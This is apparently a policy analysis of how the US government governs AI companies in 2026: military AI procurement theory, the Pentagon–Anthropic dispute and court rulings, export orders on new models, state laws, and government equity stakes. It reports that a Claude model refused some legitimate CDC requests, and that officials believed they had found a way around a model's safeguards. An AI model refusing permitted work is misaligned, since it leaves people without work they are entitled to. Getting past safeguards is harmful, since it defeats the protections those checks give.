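Other studies support this. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis behind the 3.4-month figure, dates the faster growth from about 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives a doubling time of four to nine months from about 2010, compared with 17 to 29 months before. Epoch AI (2026) puts the doubling time for leading language models since 2020 at 5.2 months, which is rapid but no faster than in the supposedly slow years. Johansen and Kruck also apply their measure inconsistently. They call technological change strong in the 2000s and moderate in the late 2010s, although by their own account computing power grew at about the same rate in both periods.

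The patent evidence is not much better. Johansen and Kruck cite the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* for a plateau in the 2010s, but the report describes steady growth, from 21,806 AI patents in 2000 to 101,876 in 2019. Another of their sources, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports ten times as many AI patent applications in 2019 as in 2013.

Patents are a doubtful measure of technological change. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so the global total depends heavily on how Chinese organisations use patents. AI patent grants in the United States have fallen by about 7% since 2023 (IFI CLAIMS, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, 2026), yet American companies released much more capable models over the same period.

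Johansen and Kruck could reply that officials respond to what they notice, and few of them follow statistics on computing power. Their reading of official statements partly supports this, since they find that fear of China displaced excitement about technology in the later 2010s. But officials who said the country faced a "Sputnik moment" in AI were probably alarmed by both China and the technology. A theory about perceptions is also harder to test, because two readers of the same speech can disagree about what worried the speaker.

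### Overlapping phases and a single country

The programmes fit the four phases only loosely. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy several months before the Defense Innovation Unit, but Johansen and Kruck place the strategy in a later phase than the unit. They count a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as evidence for the mid to late 2010s, and a DARPA campaign that began in 2018 as evidence for the early 2020s. Project Maven began in the middle of the period of in-house building but relied on outside companies from the start.

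Some of the labels are debatable too. Johansen and Kruck treat the Defense Innovation Unit's power to sign other transactions as part of hard regulation, although these agreements exist to avoid regulations. They acknowledge that modes can overlap and claim only to identify the main one in each period, but they give no rule for choosing it.

A larger difficulty is that Johansen and Kruck have four periods for the four cells in their table, so only one case supports each prediction. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue in *The governor's dilemma* that every government relies on agents and faces this problem, so one field in one country is a small test. Johansen and Kruck expect similar patterns in India, Israel and Britain, and think China's government also faces the trade-off, but they leave those studies to others.

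The Strategic Computing Initiative, which falls outside the periods Johansen and Kruck study, is a partial test of their table and contradicts its prediction. DARPA launched the initiative in 1983, when rivalry with the Soviet Union was intense. The table predicts a command-based mode whenever rivalry is strong, whatever the pace of technology, but DARPA chose partnership. Johansen and Kruck miss this because they measure rivalry only against China.

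Future Combat Systems is a reason to doubt the trade-off. Closer supervision by officials who understood the technology would probably have improved the programme, because they could have rejected its unrealistic requirements. The government would then have both gained control and got more from its contractors. Johansen and Kruck present in-house expertise mainly as a replacement for companies, but a government also needs it to supervise them. The trade-off seems most convincing when officials try to control work they do not understand.

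### The explanations they reject

Johansen and Kruck consider three other explanations for the changes in American policy. One is that military AI is a young field with few vested interests, so its institutions are easy to change. They agree that this made reform easier, but it doesn't explain why successive reforms went in opposite directions.

Party politics is another possible explanation, but the timing is good evidence against it for the years studied. Regulation was light under George W. Bush, as might be expected of a Republican, but it stayed light through Barack Obama's first term. The shift towards in-house capacity began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, a Republican who might have been expected to favour business.

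They also consider lobbying, on the assumption that companies want protection when they fall behind foreign competitors. American AI companies stayed ahead throughout, and the chip export ban hurt some of them. Their account covers weak companies seeking protection, but not successful companies that want the government to buy faster and ask fewer questions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Palantir, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pressed for wider use of other transactions, and the Pentagon has moved in that direction.

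### What the table predicts for 2026

Both pressures are now strong. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute whose spending figures Johansen and Kruck used, puts US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion. The US therefore spent about 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.7 times in 2015. AI is also advancing very quickly, so the table predicts hard regulation.

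Some of Washington's actions fit this pattern. The Pentagon insists it should be able to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and it penalised Anthropic for keeping such limits. The export controls that Johansen and Kruck describe were also binding rules with penalties.

Much other federal policy favors looser control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transactions a preferred way to buy software in 2025 and abolished the process that set detailed requirements before the military could buy or build a system. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. President Trump has asked AI companies to give the government 30 days to review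 new models before release, but compliance is voluntary. Stanford HAI describes federal AI policy as moving towards deregulation, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

The Pentagon is therefore demanding more say over how it uses AI while asking less about how companies build and test it. This combination does not appear in the table. Johansen and Kruck were right that strong rivalry would make officials more inclined to command, but they also expected those officials to write and enforce detailed rules. The change of president in 2025 and the companies' lobbying may explain the looser rules better than either of the two pressures Johansen and Kruck describe.

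Johansen and Kruck accept that their theory fails if the modes do not follow the pressures. Several more years of voluntary reviews and lighter purchasing rules, while rivalry stayed strong and technology kept changing quickly, would count heavily against it. So would a decision to build the most capable models in government laboratories, which the table predicts only when technology is changing more slowly. Compulsory testing before release, with inspectors and fines, would support the theory. But they do not say how quickly policy should respond to the pressures, and they expect officials to become dissatisfied with every mode. Without a time limit, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any result as a delay or as the start of the next reform.

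## How the US government controls AI companies it does not own

The US government buys AI models from private companies and worries about what those companies offer to everyone else. It therefore seeks control over what customers, including the military, may do with a model, and over whether, when, and to whom a company may release one. In 2026 the government made demands about use but mostly made requests about release. The exception was a June export order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks.

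### Contracts, compulsion and exclusion

AI companies normally control how their models are used by contract, requiring customers to accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. A government that dislikes the policy can negotiate, pay more or buy elsewhere, but it can't rewrite the terms alone. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. His instruction bound only the officials, so companies could still decline to sign.

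A contract also gives the supplier only limited control. In one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy on military systems. Anthropic could not see what the military asked its Claude models to do. It would probably have learned that the Pentagon had broken the terms only if someone had told it.

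The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The government still has to pay, but a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The act works best for goods that a company already sells, such as steel. It works less well in a dispute over terms, because its regulations let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or who wants something it does not supply. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not, so no court had to decide whether these exceptions applied. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the military, so the terms were negotiable.

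Two laws also let officials exclude a supplier whose products might compromise government computer systems. One of them, Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, covers only the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress passed it because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code, and it defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. The defense secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which other measures the department considered. The secretary cannot use the section to keep a company out of other agencies or to order every defense contractor to stop dealing with it.

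The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person". A company facing exclusion normally gets notice and a chance to respond, though officials can postpone both in urgent national security cases. The company then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

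### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a trusted military supplier before the dispute. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

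In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued about the bans by email for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

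Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model would fix only the unintended collection, and might widen the gap in the law.

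The word "lawful" mattered a great deal, because Anthropic would have given up little by accepting the clause if the law already prohibited everything it feared. But Amodei thought the law on surveillance had gaps, and many of the limits on autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite. Hegseth could answer that Congress should fill such gaps, since a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation.

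### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth said the military needed unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose, and that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The department based its formal case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that terms stricter than the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto", and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

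To support this, Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a broader argument that does not depend on either incident. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Ukraine's experience with Starlink in 2022 shows that a supplier can withhold such a technology.

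Anthropic had much less power over Claude than SpaceX had over Starlink. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a Claude model does not change once it is on a military system, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it. In the San Francisco case, the government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might plant something harmful in a future version, which any AI supplier could do.

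The proposed telephone call is the more worrying of Michael's two incidents, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer. However, the call concerned exceptions to the two bans and did not affect ordinary operations. In the other incident, an executive asked about the operation but did nothing more, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A supplier has more practical influence through how it trains its model than through its contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners helped resolve the problem. The district court found no sign of malice, but the refusals show that a model can decline work without anyone at the company deciding so at the time, and that officials need to test for this before they rely on a model.

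### The ultimatum and the sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the government can hardly depend on a company that is too dangerous to buy from. They made more sense as bargaining, since Anthropic wanted to avoid both.

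Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

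Michael wrote his memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under both supply chain laws the next day. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours of Trump's post, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the sanctions. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was large enough to survive such a loss, but a smaller company that depended on the Pentagon might have had to give in.

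### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the D.C. Circuit reviews exclusions under the 2018 act but not those under Section 3252. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that the exclusion did not meet the requirements of Section 3252, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage and the Pentagon had not really explained why milder measures would fail. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded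 that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael insisting that the designation still applied. His claim had some merit, because the exclusion under the 2018 act was not part of the case before Lin.

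In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the case continued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases of AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

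| Measure in 2026 | Who ordered it | Legal basis | Result by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to all federal use of Anthropic's technology | Trump, 27 February | No statute named | Lin found that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth, 27 February | None, as the government conceded | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion from national security systems | Hegseth, 3 March | Section 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
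| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Hegseth, 3 March | The 2018 act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic sought a rehearing |

The difference between the laws probably explains part of the split, since the 2018 act does not require an adversary, but it can't explain all of it, because the D.C. Circuit also found no constitutional violation. Lin's view of the government's motives seems more convincing. Officials publicly attacked Anthropic's rhetoric, and Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But a court that gives the defense secretary wide latitude to judge security risks will require less evidence of that fear.

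Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, while Congress's words point to different threats.

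The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case, so going into December the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies could buy Claude, and contractors could use it for other customers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

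### What rival suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, so his judgement needs independent support. Google agreed to supply AI for classified networks that spring.

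Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, writing in their personal capacities. Retired senior officers, former heads of the military services and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting the company. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court.

The Pentagon could buy comparable models from other suppliers without Anthropic's two bans, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto over military operations. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company considered dangerous, but the military could still try those uses with another company's model.

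### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

Federal control over release has been much weaker. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of that year. It relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers did not need permission to release their models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* connects the revocation to his administration's preference for lighter regulation.

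Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 restored some of the government's early access to new models, but made it voluntary for developers. It directed officials to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the scheme that officials had to design by 1 August. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies, let the government use the model before release, and work with officials to choose which other organisations get early access.

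The government gets the model up to 30 days before those other organisations do, so its review may finish well before the public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A company can therefore skip the review, or release a model that worries the reviewers, without breaching the order.

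A test of abilities measures danger better than the amount of computing used in training, because a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. But a developer can easily count calculations itself, whereas it must rely on officials to learn whether its model qualifies under a classified test. The scheme also focuses on cyber abilities, so it is poor at detecting other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

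Companies may still take part because they want government customers or information that only intelligence agencies have. They may also hope that cooperation will protect them from harsher measures, a motive that became stronger ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Mythos and Fable 5

The limits on Mythos, Anthropic's powerful cybersecurity model, began as the company's own decision. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which provided Mythos for defensive work. The company briefed senior officials before letting any outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access.

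The government was keen to use Mythos. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together, and Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended the designation in May while other officials looked for ways to adopt Mythos.

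On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mainly to vetted organisations. Three days later it announced that the government had ordered it, under export controls, to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

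According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company objected that its own tests had found only a few bugs, which were already known. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

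The government restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic stopped serving everyone because it could not safely separate them from its other customers. A company that could reliably check users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

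Trump's order disclaimed only the use of its own voluntary scheme as a licensing system, and left officials' existing powers under other laws intact. Export controls let officials interrupt a release quickly, but they are a clumsy way to manage one. Officials acted after customers had begun using Fable 5. The controls also focus more on who receives a technology than on whether it is safe, so they would be poorly suited to a danger that came mainly from American users.

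This order also worked faster than the export rules on encryption in the 1990s, because Anthropic could switch its models off. Some forecasters expect measures like these to add up to soft nationalisation, in which the government gains control over AI companies while private investors still own them.

### What states and the Federal Trade Commission can compel

Some states have made disclosures compulsory, while federal review remains voluntary. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million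 for a first violation.

Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws give outsiders more information, but they do not require a company to get a state's permission before releasing a model. They also may not last, since the law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

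The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand evidence without a new AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies reportedly received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

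The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that misleads customers about its safeguards. It has less power over a company that admits a danger and releases the model anyway, unless it can show that the release is unfair to consumers. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how the company designs its models.

### Elected officials and suppliers that refuse

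The government's strongest argument is about accountability, since nobody elected Amodei. If each of a dozen suppliers kept its own list of forbidden operations, commanders would struggle to plan around them. Another company might also refuse an operation for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as protecting its sales in a rival country.

This is a good reason to let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, which Anthropic never disputed, but not to punish the company by ordering others to stop doing business with it. If a supplier declines a contract, the government can still buy elsewhere, develop its own model or ask Congress for help. The argument for compelling a supplier is stronger when no other can do the work, because refusing then amounts to a veto. In that case, the Defense Production Act would be a more honest tool than a blacklist. Officials would have to admit that they needed the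 company, pay it, and defend their reading of the law if it sued.

Letting suppliers refuse has some value even when they are wrong. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and it has less reason to report those failures if officials might treat its doubts as hostility. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic's refusal also drew the public into a disagreement that had begun in private emails.

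The conditions an AI company places on government use of its models are weak protection for the public. They cover only that company's products, its managers can drop them, and they may be impossible to enforce on a classified network. A ban on AI mass surveillance that applies to every model the government buys would have to come from Congress.

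## What a government gains by owning shares

A government that can't get what it wants from an AI company by contract can try to own part of it instead. President Trump raised the idea for the leading American developers in June 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of each. How much control either plan would give the government depends on the rights attached to its shares, since a company can divide those rights among different holders.

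An ordinary share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote at shareholder meetings. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat, which lets its chosen director question managers and vote on major decisions, or information rights, which let it see accounts and plans not shown to other shareholders. A veto right stops the company from taking certain decisions without the holder's consent. Votes and profits can also be separated. Anthropic's founders have a share with a great many votes and no claim on profits, while its business partners have a claim on profits but few or no votes.

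### Five per cent of OpenAI

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, describes early talks that could also lead to 5% stakes in other AI developers. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so the stake would be worth

$852 billion × 0.05 = $42.6 billion.

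That is about $125 for each American. If the stake were ordinary shares, 5% couldn't block a merger on its own, because American company law generally lets a majority decide the questions that shareholders vote on. The stake wouldn't help the government choose OpenAI's directors either, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. The government would own a very valuable asset, but the shares would give it less influence than it already has as a customer.

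A golden share lets its holder, usually a government, veto named decisions whatever the size of its stake. When the British government privatised the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1987, it kept a golden share with a face value of £1, mainly to prevent a foreign takeover. A golden share in OpenAI could let the US government block a sale of the company, though an investor would pay almost nothing for it. The veto covers only the decisions listed, so if the list included only sales and relocations, the government could not use the share to block the release of a dangerous model.

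### What the government already holds

By July 2026 the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals for shares or similar stakes, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). At least four agencies hold the stakes, and the government publishes no single list. Only one agency, a development bank that Congress designed for investments abroad, has clear legal authority to own shares. When the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but the current stakes have neither.

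The rights differ a great deal from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Formal say in decisions | Other influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel's stakes in start-ups | Yes, but In-Q-Tel owns the shares | Little; sometimes a board observer with no vote | Contracts with intelligence agencies |
| Intel, August 2025 | About 10% | Votes that it must nearly always cast with the board | A financial penalty if Intel gives up control of its foundry |
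| MP Materials, July 2025 | About 15%, if the government converts all its holdings | Votes on any holdings it converts to ordinary shares | A ten-year price guarantee and magnet purchases |
| US Steel, June 2025 | None | One director and a veto over listed decisions | Tariffs and other trade policy |

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor that the CIA set up in 1999 to find useful technology in start-ups. It usually combines a small investment with a contract to adapt the product for intelligence agencies. In 2003 it backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company the next year. In-Q-Tel's shares gave the CIA no control over Google Earth, but a small stake and a contract were enough because the agency wanted access to the software rather than control of the company.

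The Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths manufacturers need for strong magnets, to reduce dependence on China. It also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product and arranged to buy the output of a new magnet factory. Managers who displeased the Pentagon would risk losing their most dependable customer, so these contracts probably give it more influence than the shares do.

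### Intel's obedient shareholder

The Intel stake is the largest in the portfolio, but it gives the government little say in the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government paid with $8.9 billion it had already promised Intel, mostly as subsidies for chip factories. It received up to 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47, and some of them stay in escrow until Intel receives money under a Pentagon chip programme. The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It may vote freely only where the law requires it, where Intel might break the agreement, or where a proposal would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

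A block of votes pledged to the board helps management, and Intel warned its other shareholders that they would have less influence. Roytburg adds that the government has no board seat or information rights, and that the deal cancelled the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant. In effect, officials gave up conditions they could have enforced for a chance of profit.

They did keep one strong deterrent. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. This right lasts five years. By July 2026 the government's original shares were worth $42 billion, or about $97 each. At that price, ignoring the effect of the new shares on the old ones, the discount would be worth

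240.5 million × ($97 − $20) ≈ $18.5 billion,

and the other shareholders would bear the cost. Intel remains free to sell the foundry. But its shares traded below $25 when it signed the agreement, so the rise in the price has made the penalty about sixteen times larger without anyone renegotiating it.

### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to give the US government a golden share to win approval for its nearly $15 billion purchase of US Steel. The law firm Cravath describes this single share of "Class G" stock as impossible to sell and without economic benefit. The Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) lists actions that need the government's consent, including closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, moving the headquarters and buying American competitors.

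Company documents require the consent of Donald J. Trump, by name, while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House said that the power belonged to whoever held the office, but the wording of the documents contradicts this. In November 2025, Trump delegated the veto to a Commerce Department official and appointed a lawyer from the same department as a director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

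The best-known use of the golden share came before that letter. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked, though it did not plan to lay off the workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the share to block the move, and US Steel reversed its decision. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025) quotes the White House taking credit, while US Steel refused to discuss the conversations. The timing makes the White House's account believable. But Granite City is protected only until 2027, while the other plants are protected until 2035, so the threat may only have postponed the decision.

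A veto can also fail to cover what matters most to the people it is supposed to protect. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that US Steel can still move work to non-union plants within the United States, which the union had feared most. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the share could help the union in that year's pay talks by protecting jobs it would otherwise have to bargain for, but called it "a wild card" in the hands of a president who isn't consistently pro-union. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November with a tentative agreement that includes $4.5 billion of investment at union sites. Unions also win such promises without golden shares, so the agreement is weak evidence that the share helped.

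Nippon Steel's chief, Eiji Hashimoto, said soon after the purchase that the company kept "sufficient managerial freedom", according to Hult (2025). The dispute over Granite City came three months later.

### The proposals for AI companies

OpenAI first approached the White House about a stake more than a year before the 5% figure became public. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give Americans a share of AI's growth. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the money into Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for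 children.

Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of half their stock on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and hand them over, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and name directors.

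Neither idea had been carried out by early December. Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. OpenAI's offer had not led to an announced deal, and a deal might also need an act of Congress. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies. When asked about taking shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

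### Sharing the money

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and so owe the public a share of the wealth. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, proposes paying out 5% of the fund each year. On $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Vice President JD Vance has said Trump also supports giving Americans a stake, though he prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

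Shares have an advantage over a tax on profits because they can gain value years before a company makes a profit. But they are an unreliable source of income. AI companies pay small dividends or none, so Sanders's fund might have to sell shares to pay households, and every sale would reduce its voting power. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a much larger claim than a 5% stake, and it collects that from every profitable company.

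Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute rejects Sanders's comparison with the funds in Norway and Alaska. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes his objection that those governments invested money from resources they already owned or controlled. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer Sanders's claim that the public helped to create AI.

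### Public control

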